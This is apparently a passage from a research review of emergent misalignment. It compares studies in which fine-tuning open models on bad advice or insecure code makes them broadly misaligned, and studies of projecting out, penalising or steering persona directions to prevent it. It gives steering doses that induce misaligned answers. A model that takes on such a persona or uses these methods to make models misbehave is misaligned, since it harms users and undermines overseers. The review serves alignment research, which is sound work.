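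Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona direction can cause misaligned answers without the other changes that fine-tuning made. They extracted a direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text. Across three training seeds, the second checkpoint gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In a larger run with 2,000 answers per condition, the rates were 3.55% with the persona direction, 0.90% with a random one, 0.55% with nothing added, and 0.38% with a direction for sentiment, which is unrelated to misalignment.

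The effect is small, and at higher doses the recipient's answers became incoherent. It appears specific to the persona, since misaligned answers turned up on all eight test questions and none of the controls had nearly as large an effect. The three seeds are a slightly favourable sample, because a fourth fine-tuning run produced too few misaligned answers for Drake and Eberstadt to compute a direction from it.

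Drake and Eberstadt needed a second model because the first, a base model with no chat training, could not display the persona. Adding the direction mostly destroyed the model's coherence, but a simple classifier could still detect the persona in its activity. They conclude that the base model represents the persona but can't express it in coherent answers. This is a reason not to treat a failed attempt to add a direction as proof that the direction is missing.

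### Steering individual features

Sparse-autoencoder features, such as the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, allow a finer test because researchers can steer them one at a time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

For each model, the researchers compared a fine-tune on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a fine-tune on good advice about the same subject. They listed the features whose activity differed most, read descriptions of what each responds to, and picked 126 that seemed related to misalignment, such as features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation, refusal and the assistant role. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when the researchers amplified them in a well-behaved model. The strongest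 was a feature in Gemma 3 that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Amplifying it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning the same model had produced at most 35%.

Vetter and colleagues used a better control than most. They drew their random features from the same list of features that had changed most during fine-tuning, so these differed from the chosen features mainly in what they seemed to mean. In the three models compared this way, a random feature at its best steering strength produced 0.06 to 0.20% misaligned answers on average, against 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering worked, so a feature that fine-tuning strengthens a lot does not necessarily matter.

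The researchers also tried to correct the misaligned models by turning down individual features. Turning down one Gemma 2 feature, which they call "megalomaniacal declarations", brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects. But the features that were most effective at causing misalignment often did little to reduce it when turned down. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the strongest one did not reliably help. Steering can evidently produce misalignment through a character that the fine-tuned model isn't using.

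Turning up features that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well. Strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered misalignment in the medical Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%, and strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it in the medical Gemma 2 model from 27.5% to 1.3%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses similar evidence to describe some features as driving misalignment and others, several of them related to answering questions or giving advice, as protecting against it. If so, fine-tuning could still weaken the protective features when only the misaligned persona is constrained.

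### Swapping attention heads

Fine-tuned models could share a direction but compute it in different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts among the attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that separately add their output to the residual stream.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each of the three resulting models. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original one. They measured how far each replacement turned the residual stream at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction, and ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers by this score. The same three heads were in the top five for every fine-tune.

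They then ran each misaligned model but replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads on the same text. This amounts to clamping a component instead of a direction. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each matching the top five in the number of heads per layer.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
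|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, and the chosen heads outperformed all ten random sets in every model. The medical result is much weaker than the other two because random heads also gave some improvement there. Each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine questions.

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another and measured how much the recipient preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the transferred outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own. But all the fixed answers came from the medical model, and the three fine-tunes used the same random seed.

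The experiment doesn't show that training changed these particular heads. A head's output depends on earlier layers, so replacing the output also undoes changes that fine-tuning made in those layers.

### One shared direction or several

Soligo and colleagues concluded that different fine-tunes converge on similar representations of misalignment. If they are right, a researcher could find one direction, hold it fixed, and protect a model against many kinds of bad data. Nadaf also found evidence of convergence by comparing how fine-tuning had shifted the residual stream in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. His index of agreement between the shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated adapters.

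All of these comparisons, including Haseeb and Tahir's, use datasets of bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added datasets in other formats and found that the agreement did not extend to them. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the cosine between the medical and financial directions averaged 0.77, but the cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04, which makes them nearly perpendicular.

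The format of the data seems to matter as well as the subject. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as programming tasks, with much the same content, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on both versions. The directions from the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.46. The direction from the ordinary medical data had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with one from a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which is unrelated to medicine but also written as conversation.

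They also removed directions from the medical Olmo model, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%, more than triple the original rate. The comparison didn't include removing a random direction, so it's hard to say how much of the rise is specific to insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt had found neither a benefit nor such harm in a similar test.

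Drake and Eberstadt question the cosines themselves. Activity in the residual stream varies far more along some dimensions than others, and two directions can look similar just because both have a large component along one of these. *Whitening* corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activity varies equally in every direction. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the activity, the whitened cosine between $u$ and $v$ is

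$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}.$$

Suppose activity has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.92. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. These point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.6.

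Drake and Eberstadt computed whitened cosines between the persona directions from insecure code and from medical, financial and sports advice. The highest was 0.27, between code and medical advice, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. The financial and sports directions had an ordinary cosine of 0.57 but a whitened one of 0.04. All six whitened values were higher than those for directions unrelated to misalignment. But training on the same insecure code with different seeds produced directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise can't account for the low overlap between datasets. They describe the persona as a partly shared subspace in which each dataset strengthens a largely distinct direction.

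Low whitened cosines are compatible with the successful transfer that Soligo and colleagues reported, because projection works on the unwhitened stream. If two directions have an unwhitened cosine of 0.8, projecting out one removes 64% of the other's squared length, whatever their whitened cosine. Removal can therefore transfer from one advice dataset to another even if most of the overlap between their directions is in a dimension that the model uses heavily for many purposes.

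The evidence for a direction shared across model families is weaker. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same insecure code and measured code spillover, the number of answers containing unrequested code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced spillover by 21 to 51 answers out of 115. Random directions had almost no effect in three of the models and gave mixed results in Gemma. When Syed mapped a direction from one family into the activation space of another, subtracting it reduced spillover by up to 46 answers, but random or perpendicular directions had comparable effects, so the transfer is not evidence of a common persona.

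Even within each model, Syed's results are fairly weak evidence about personas. His direction is the average difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, so subtracting it partly reverses the fine-tuning, whatever the model learned from it. Adding the direction to the original model had no effect in three of the four models. Writing an unwanted piece of code is also very different from giving a malicious answer.

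Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the original models were told to act evil instead, the average correlation was nearly zero. Li and colleagues reason that a model playing a villain gives harmful answers regardless of the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model does so mostly when the prompt resembles its training data.

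The correlations behind that average vary widely. For the models told to act evil, they ranged from 0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model scored −0.65, almost the same as the Olmo model told to act evil. The finding does count against a persona that is equally strong on every prompt, but it is compatible with one that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data. The removal and injection results would still hold for a persona of that kind.

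If a direction from bad medical advice is held fixed during training, it might therefore protect against bad financial advice but not against insecure code. Nadaf's four-dimensional subspace is safer in this respect, because he extracted it from several subjects, including code, without relying on any one misaligned model.

### When removing "evil" makes a model worse

*Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports opposite effects. The team mapped directions in language models for personality traits, including psychology's Big Five, the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and traits such as evil and sycophancy. They also built a *semantic valence vector*, meant to capture how socially good or bad something is. Removing the evil direction or the valence vector drove misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them brought it below 3%, so the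 team calls these directions guardrails. Vectors from an ordinary instruction-tuned model also worked in misaligned models fine-tuned from it.

The valence vector is the easier of the two to explain. If it points towards good conduct, it resembles the protective features that OpenAI describes, and removing it should make a model behave worse, while adding more of it should improve the model's behaviour.

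The effects of the evil direction are harder to explain. Part of the explanation may be that zero is an arbitrary value, as Marshall and colleagues showed for refusal. Suppose a well-behaved model normally has an evil coordinate of −4 and a misaligned one has −1. Projecting out the direction sets both to 0, which is further towards evil than either started. This could explain why removing the direction does harm, but not why amplifying it would help. Amplifying it would help only if the direction did something like detect evil, so that a stronger signal made the model more likely to avoid it.

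Differences in how researchers extract the direction don't obviously explain the conflicting results. Nadaf also extracted his persona direction from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and in his experiments adding it caused misalignment and removing it helped. Until someone tests both directions in the same model with the same test, it is unsafe to assume that a well-behaved model doesn't need a direction labelled "evil". This problem affects clamping less than projecting out, whichever role the direction plays.

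## Holding the persona direction out during narrow fine-tuning

Researchers have to constrain a persona direction during training to find out whether a model needs it to become misaligned. Several teams have done this with narrow fine-tuning, which makes it the best-tested of the four combinations. In every successful case, the constraint prevented most or all of the emergent misalignment. It is harder to determine whether the constrained models still learned the narrow task.

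### Concept-ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the basic method, *concept-ablation fine-tuning*, in 2025. They fine-tune a model until it is misaligned, then compare its internal activity with the original model's. They break the difference down into candidate directions using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. A person examines what each candidate responds to and picks the ones that look related to the unwanted behaviour. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again with those directions projected out, and test it with the projection switched off.

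Drake and Eberstadt report that holding the persona direction out during fine-tuning on insecure code reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. If the original models almost never misbehaved, this blocked about 90% of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning in the Qwen model and about 83% in the Mistral model.

Nadaf mentions two less favorable findings from the same work. When the researchers skipped the human selection and projected out the leading principal components, both the misalignment and the intended skill disappeared. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as the projection, so the method is mainly useful to someone who can't change the data. The first finding matters more here because it shows that a constraint can block emergent misalignment just by interfering with learning.

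### Projecting out a persona found in advance

Concept ablation needs a misaligned model to find its directions, but Nadaf extracted his persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow fine-tuning. He then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which took about 375 weight updates. On every forward pass, he projected up to four directions out of the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, for every token.

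The projection was removed before testing. Over three training runs and 83 questions, the ordinary fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time (95% interval: 21.3% to 34.6%). The model trained with the persona projected out gave none in 2,100 answers. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The original model had also given no misaligned answers on the standard questions, so the fraction of the increase in misaligned answers that was blocked is 1.00 for the persona and 0.01 for the random subspace.

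Nadaf repeated the experiment under several other conditions, with 700 answers for each new run:

| Condition | Ordinary fine-tuning | Persona projected out |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-sports advice instead of financial advice | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 25.3% | 0.02% |
| Overlap with the assistant direction removed | 27.7% | 0.0% |

The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565. Projecting out the persona could therefore have changed the assistant's behaviour in general, and the lower misalignment might have been a side effect. For the last row, Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the persona subspace and trained again, and the model still gave no misaligned answers.

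The projected model also stayed coherent, with an average coherence score of 96.3, compared with 85.9 for the ordinary fine-tune. The projection seems to have prevented misalignment rather than merely slowed it. The ordinary model's misalignment rate was already 30.0% a quarter of the way through training, while the projected model's was zero at all four checkpoints. If the projection had only slowed misalignment, some should have appeared by the end of the second pass.

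The random control is weaker than the result it supports, because Nadaf used one random subspace for all three training runs and didn't match it to the persona direction in how heavily the model uses each.

### Did the model learn the bad advice?

Before running the experiment, Nadaf decided that a successful intervention should keep the narrow behaviour within five percentage points of its usual rate. The ordinary fine-tuned model showed the behaviour in 90.2% of the relevant answers. The model with the persona direction projected out during fine-tuning showed it in 0.0%.

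This is a serious confound. If the projection stopped the model from learning the narrow task, the model had nothing to generalize to other questions, so the result can't show that the persona causes the generalization.

However, the collapse partly results from how it was measured. Nadaf had no separate set of financial questions for this test. He reused the models' earlier answers, kept the coherent ones about the subject of the training data, and counted an answer as following the training if its alignment score was below 50. He measured broad misalignment with the same judge and scale, but with a cut-off of 30 and answers on other subjects.

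Suppose, for example, that the ordinary fine-tune's answer about pensions scores 35 for alignment and its answer about boredom scores 25. The pension answer counts as learned narrow behaviour and the boredom answer as broad misalignment. The projection raised the average alignment score by 59 points. If both answers rose by that much, they would score 94 and 84, and neither would count any more. Anything that raises alignment scores this much will bring both measures to zero, whatever the model has learned.

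The control with harmless data has the same flaw. Nadaf trained a model on good medical advice with the persona projected out, and it kept a perfect narrow score of 1.000. But this model's answers counted as following the training if they scored at least 50 for alignment, so higher alignment could only raise its narrow score. Projecting out a random subspace left the narrow score at 0.894, but it hadn't changed the model's alignment, so that result doesn't resolve the problem either. The measure also compares different sets of answers, since 824 answers from the ordinary fine-tune qualified for it and only 236 from the projected one.

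So the score of 0.000 is poor evidence that the model failed to learn the bad advice, though there is also no good evidence that it learned it. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may itself be part of the persona's disposition. In that case, no constraint on the persona could remove the broad behaviour without removing the narrow one. The projection may also have removed something more general, such as the ability to portray any bad character.

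Nadaf tested the ability to play bad characters with 120 prompts, such as requests for a villain's dialogue. The test measures how much more probable the model makes a coherent, in-character answer than a refusal or a derailed answer. He didn't run it on the projected model, but he did run it on a model trained under a different constraint, which stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions shared by three misaligned models. The score fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same constraint on random directions left it at 9.56. The constraint barely reduced misaligned answers (from 22.6% to 20.9%), so this result is only weak evidence about what the projection did, but it shows that blocking misalignment-related changes can damage a model's ability to play bad characters.

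The model might also have learned to give bad advice only when the persona direction is projected out, a possibility Nadaf's tests don't address. The later layers always received a persona coordinate of zero during training, but received the model's usual persona activity again during testing. Testing the same weights with the projection on would reveal this, but Nadaf reports rates only with it off. Such a model would be safe in ordinary use, but it would have learned more than the reported rates suggest.

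### A single direction and insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a rank-32 LoRA on the insecure-code dataset, for which the narrow skill is easier to measure separately. They projected a single persona direction out of a band of late layers on every forward pass. They call this persona-orthogonal fine-tuning. The direction was the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers, taken from models that had become misaligned under LoRA. As in Nadaf's experiment, they tested the model with the projection off.

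| Fine-tuning run | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.75% | – | – |
| Random direction projected out | 4.4% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Persona direction projected out | 1.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which rarely counts as misaligned. A constraint could therefore lower the overall misalignment rate by making the model write more code. The results in the coherent prose column show that this isn't the main explanation. Taking the original model's rate as zero, the blocked fraction there is 0.66 for the persona direction and 0.07 for the random one.

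The persona run also kept most of the coding behaviour, with an insecure-code rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4% for the random run. There is no matching figure for the ordinary fine-tune, but Drake and Eberstadt give a rate of 27.8% for ordinary training in a related experiment. That would mean both projected models had learned much less than usual. Removing one random direction should hardly affect learning, though, so the two experiments may have measured insecure code differently. In either case, the random run is the more useful comparison. It produced only slightly more insecure code than the persona run but nearly three times as many misaligned answers, so the difference in how much insecure code they wrote probably can't explain the result.

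The evidence is also limited because each condition had only one training run. Of the 800 answers from each trained model, about 38 were misaligned in the ordinary run, 35 in the random run and 13 in the persona run. The gap between 35 and 13 is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers, but it could reflect variation between training runs.

Drake and Eberstadt also asked why training on code would strengthen a persona. They steered the original model towards the persona and measured the effect on its training loss, which is lower when the model gives the training answers higher probability. For insecure code, loss fell as the persona was strengthened, with a slope of −0.52. For a random direction, the slope was about zero. They conclude that the persona is a shortcut that a small LoRA can use to fit the data instead of building a new skill. Blocking the shortcut forces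 training to teach the skill in some other way, which fits with a model that writes insecure code without the broad misconduct.

However, the slope for the secure version of the same dataset was −0.37. Most of the persona's benefit therefore seems to come from something the two datasets share, such as their format, and only the 0.15 difference between the slopes is specific to insecure code.

Another of their experiments had a similar result without intervening on the persona direction. They added text to the training prompts describing the insecure code as a legitimate, requested security exercise, a technique called *inoculation*. The model's activity hardly moved along the persona direction, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. This is consistent with misalignment depending on a strengthened persona. But the prompt change could have affected each separately, so the projection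 is the better test of cause.

### Penalising twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide the most thorough evidence that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Their method, BLOCK-EM, penalises the model when a small set of sparse-autoencoder features moves in the direction associated with misalignment. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on the output of layer 20 of 32.

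They began by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, which made it misaligned. They then chose the features in three stages, using 44 test prompts:

1. **Find what changed.** They compared each feature's average activity in the original and misaligned models, and kept the 250 with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.
2. **Test for cause.** They steered the original model along each feature in the direction in which fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether this caused misalignment. They also steered the misaligned model the opposite way, to see whether this reduced misalignment. The 40 best features from each group went through.
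3. **Compare at a fair strength.** Some features need a stronger push than others. For each one, the researchers found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and measured its effect there. From the features that could both cause and reduce misalignment, they chose the 20 that reduced it most.

The second stage matters most because Vetter and colleagues found that how much a feature changes poorly predicts its effect.

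They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again with a one-sided penalty on the activity $z_k$ of each chosen feature, compared with its activity $z_k^0$ in the original model. $K^+$ is the set of chosen features that rise as a model becomes misaligned, and $K^-$ the set that fall. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right],$$

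averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The researchers multiplied it by a strength $\lambda$ and added it to the ordinary training loss.

The researchers tested the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose features, with two judge models and three training runs per setting. Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate fell to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ (a blocked fraction of 0.48) and to 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$ (a blocked fraction of 0.93).

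The strongest penalty made 12% of answers incoherent, which here includes absurd and off-topic replies. Some of these might have been misaligned if the model had stayed coherent. Even if all of them had been, the total would be 14.8%, for a blocked fraction of 0.63, so the loss of coherence can't account for most of the effect. The penalty at layer 20 doesn't influence how later layers change, so the researchers also tried freezing those layers and training only the earlier ones. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3% with almost no increase in incoherent answers.

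### Wrong advice without the wider misconduct

BLOCK-EM's result is easier to interpret than Nadaf's because BLOCK-EM measured the narrow task separately. It tested the model on held-out financial questions and had the judges rate how incorrect the advice was, under different instructions from those for the misalignment test. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the penalty roughly halved the misalignment, but the model gave wrong financial advice about as often as one trained without the penalty. It still did so at a high rate under much stronger penalties. The training loss, which doesn't depend on a judge, also rose only modestly.

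A model can therefore learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. This counts against the suggestion that reckless advice and general misconduct are too closely connected to separate, at least in Llama. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's judges rated whether the advice was wrong, while Nadaf's judge rated whether it was aligned. Mistaken advice in a harmless tone could be rated both wrong and aligned, so the penalty may have removed the recklessness and left the errors in place.

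Blocking the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from training on other subjects. The researchers blocked them while fine-tuning on six subjects, including law, careers, education, cars and code with deliberate vulnerabilities. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4% of its original level. Blocking features found with health advice also reduced misalignment during training on financial advice.

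The transfer to code is somewhat surprising, because Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular in Olmo. One explanation is that a set of 20 features covers more than a single direction. Choosing features by their effect on misalignment may also filter out features specific to a subject or format. Nadaf's subspace also covers several subjects, but his training-time experiments used only financial and sports advice, so they did not test transfer to code.

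### Is it these features in particular?

As a control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 randomly chosen features, and this did not reduce misalignment. The result is only weak evidence against the possibility that penalizing any 20 features reduces misalignment by restricting what the model can learn. Most of the dictionary's 131,000 features are inactive on any given text, so penalizing random ones probably restricted the model very little.

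A better control used the 20 features whose activity had changed most during fine-tuning, chosen without testing whether they affected behaviour. Training would have changed these features a lot, so the penalty did constrain the model. Misalignment fell only partly, and much less than with the features that had passed the steering tests. The result therefore depends on which features are constrained, as well as on how much change the constraint prevents.

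The direction of the penalty matters too. The researchers randomly swapped some of the 20 features between $K^+$ and $K^-$, so that the penalty opposed beneficial changes in those features and allowed harmful ones. This protected the model much less. Penalising only the rising features or only the falling ones was also weaker than penalising both. That fits with OpenAI's evidence that fine-tuning can weaken protective features as well as strengthen harmful ones. BLOCK-EM therefore works partly by preserving features that fine-tuning would otherwise weaken, as well as by restraining a bad persona.

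As the researchers increased the number of penalised features from one to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. The three features added just before that point had little effect when penalised alone. Larger sets chosen from several misaligned models worked slightly better on average, and a set of 42 reduced misalignment by 95% to 98%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with more general ways of restraining fine-tuning. One was KL regularization, which penalizes any change in the model's output probabilities. It reduced misalignment too, but it hurt performance on the narrow task more than BLOCK-EM did. If BLOCK-EM worked only by keeping the model close to its original state, KL regularization should have done about as well. BLOCK-EM also balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompts and two methods that steer the model during or after training.

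### Necessary in what sense?

These experiments support the claim that, in an ordinary fine-tuning run, most emergent misalignment develops through changes in the persona, and that a model prevented from making those changes doesn't immediately become misaligned in another way. They don't show that emergent misalignment is impossible without the persona direction, however long training lasts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models became misaligned again when training continued for longer, despite the penalty.

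Even that claim depends on combining the studies. BLOCK-EM selected its features because steering them controlled misalignment, so they could represent late steps that every misaligned answer depends on rather than a character. Nadaf's subspace doesn't have this problem, because he built it from descriptions of a reckless speaker. But his experiment can't show that the model still learned the narrow task. If both methods hold much the same thing in place, each study supplies evidence the other lacks. Nobody has yet compared Nadaf's subspace with BLOCK-EM's features in the same model.

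The results also suggest that a single direction is not enough to block nearly all of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt blocked about two thirds of it with one direction. The nearly complete blocks used up to four directions at each of three layers, or a set of 20 features that lost much of its effect when reduced to fewer than about 13. The studies used different models and data, so the number of directions may not be the only reason for the difference.

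The three main studies cover Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their whole procedure on the smallest Llama and Qwen models, choosing new features for each, and again found large reductions in misalignment with little loss of the narrow skill. None of the studies constrained the fine-tuning of a model like GPT-4o.

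All of these successful runs used LoRA, which limits how much training can change the model. If training relies on the persona because of that limit, blocking the persona may work less well in full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused too little misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's model to test this. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused enough misalignment, but none of the three studies projected out the persona direction during that training.

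## When blocking the persona direction fails or backfires

BLOCK-EM's penalty suppressed misalignment for one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes, compared with 40% after a single pass with no penalty. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different learning-rate schedules.

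The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout the longer runs, so the 20 penalised features never shifted far in the harmful direction. Training had produced the misaligned answers some other way. If it needed only a few other directions, the original set was incomplete, but if almost any direction would have worked, this would be evidence that a model's values are spread through the network.

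### Why misalignment returned

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the three explanations described earlier: the features drifted, training used other directions in the penalised layer (layer 20), or the later layers, which were unconstrained, learned to produce misalignment themselves.

To test for drift, the researchers checked that the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activity accurately throughout the longer training. It did, but this is weak evidence against drift, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well even if one of its features no longer affects behaviour in the same way. Steering the retrained model with the original 20 features would have been a direct test, but they reused those features' scores from the first search.

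There is better evidence that the return of misalignment doesn't depend on changes in the later layers, because it still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones. They also penalised features in the final layer, where there are no later layers to bypass the constraint. This worked much less well than penalising features in layer 20, although the autoencoder for the final layer came from a slightly different version of the model.

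They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one model into another. In one experiment, they copied the original model's activity on the prompt into the misaligned model, one layer at a time, and let the misaligned model write its answer normally. Copying at layers before 20 reduced misalignment more than copying at layer 20 or later. In a second experiment, they replaced the layer-20 vector of every generated token with the original model's vector. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept everything they had learned, so they could not have produced the misalignment on their own.

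The second patch locates the misalignment at or before layer 20. It doesn't show how many directions carry it, because the patch replaces the whole vector and so removes everything that fine-tuning changed at that point.

To look for new directions, the researchers repeated their feature search on the misaligned model. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could cause in the original model to the misalignment it could remove from the misaligned one. The 20 best new features had an average score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. When they penalised the old and new features together in another long run, misalignment stayed consistently lower than when they penalised only the original set.

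Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore favour incomplete coverage as the explanation. They argue that with enough training, the earlier layers produce misalignment through directions in layer 20 that the penalty doesn't cover. The freezing and patching results are good evidence that the earlier layers are responsible. The combined penalty is weaker evidence about which directions matter, because feature sets from different misaligned models worked about equally well in the one-pass runs once they were the same size. So the combined set may have helped because it was larger, whether or not it covered the directions that training had switched to. Adding 20 features from another misaligned model would be a fair control.

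Nadaf's projection, by contrast, still held after a second pass through the data. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model trained with a penalty on a trait direction came to represent the trait along other directions. A penalty may be easier to get around because it only discourages movement along a direction, whereas a projection makes the direction unavailable. But Nadaf also blocked directions at three layers instead of one, used a different model, and couldn't show that the projected model had learned the narrow task.

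### Steering away from the persona

Constraining the persona direction can also make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed multiple of the persona direction from its residual stream. Over three training seeds, the average share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it, with an increase of 23 to 27 percentage points in every seed. The increase grew with steering strength. In one seed, the rate rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength.

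Subtracting a random direction of the same size had the opposite effect, giving rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the harm is specific to the persona direction. If the original model almost never gave misaligned answers, the blocked fraction is about −1.05, meaning that subtracting the persona direction roughly doubled the damage.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this as compensation, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens the persona to cancel the subtraction, and the model keeps the stronger persona when the steering stops. One could test this directly by measuring the persona coordinate with the steering off, which should be higher in the steered model than after ordinary fine-tuning.

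Projection doesn't cause this response, because strengthening the persona can't lower the training loss. Nadaf explains the opposite effects of steering away and projection in much the same way.

Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the training data. In their account, blocking the persona works for covertly bad data, such as insecure code, because the persona is only a shortcut for learning the task. It can backfire for openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, because the persona is then one part of a more distributed solution. But their own experiments can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the operation:

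| | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Operation** | Projection | Steering away |
| **Fine-tuning method** | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| **Model size** | 32 billion | 7 billion |
| **Effect on misalignment** | Fell by about two thirds | Roughly doubled |

Other studies make the data an unlikely explanation. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from training on risky financial and extreme-sports advice, both openly harmful, and BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment from bad health advice. The operation is the more likely cause. Full fine-tuning could also matter, since all of those successful runs used LoRA.

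### Steering towards the trait

If steering away strengthens a trait, steering towards it during training should weaken it. This is the idea behind *preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as adding the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it before testing. The added direction already supplies what training rewards, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. In the two-dimensional example, the weights still produce the original persona coordinate of 2, and adding 3 gives later layers the 5 they need.

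The same reasoning applies to another of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, in which they steered a 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona during full fine-tuning on code. The model became no more misaligned than with random steering, and they conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction isn't enough to teach it misalignment. The result adds little, because the compensation account gives no reason to expect more misalignment from this steering, and insecure code causes little misalignment in models of that size anyway.

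Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering on sycophancy and hallucination. They fine-tuned three models on data showing one trait or the other, which raised the trait's score from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. Even their strongest steering left much of the trait in place:

| Model | Sycophancy with strongest steering | Hallucination with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
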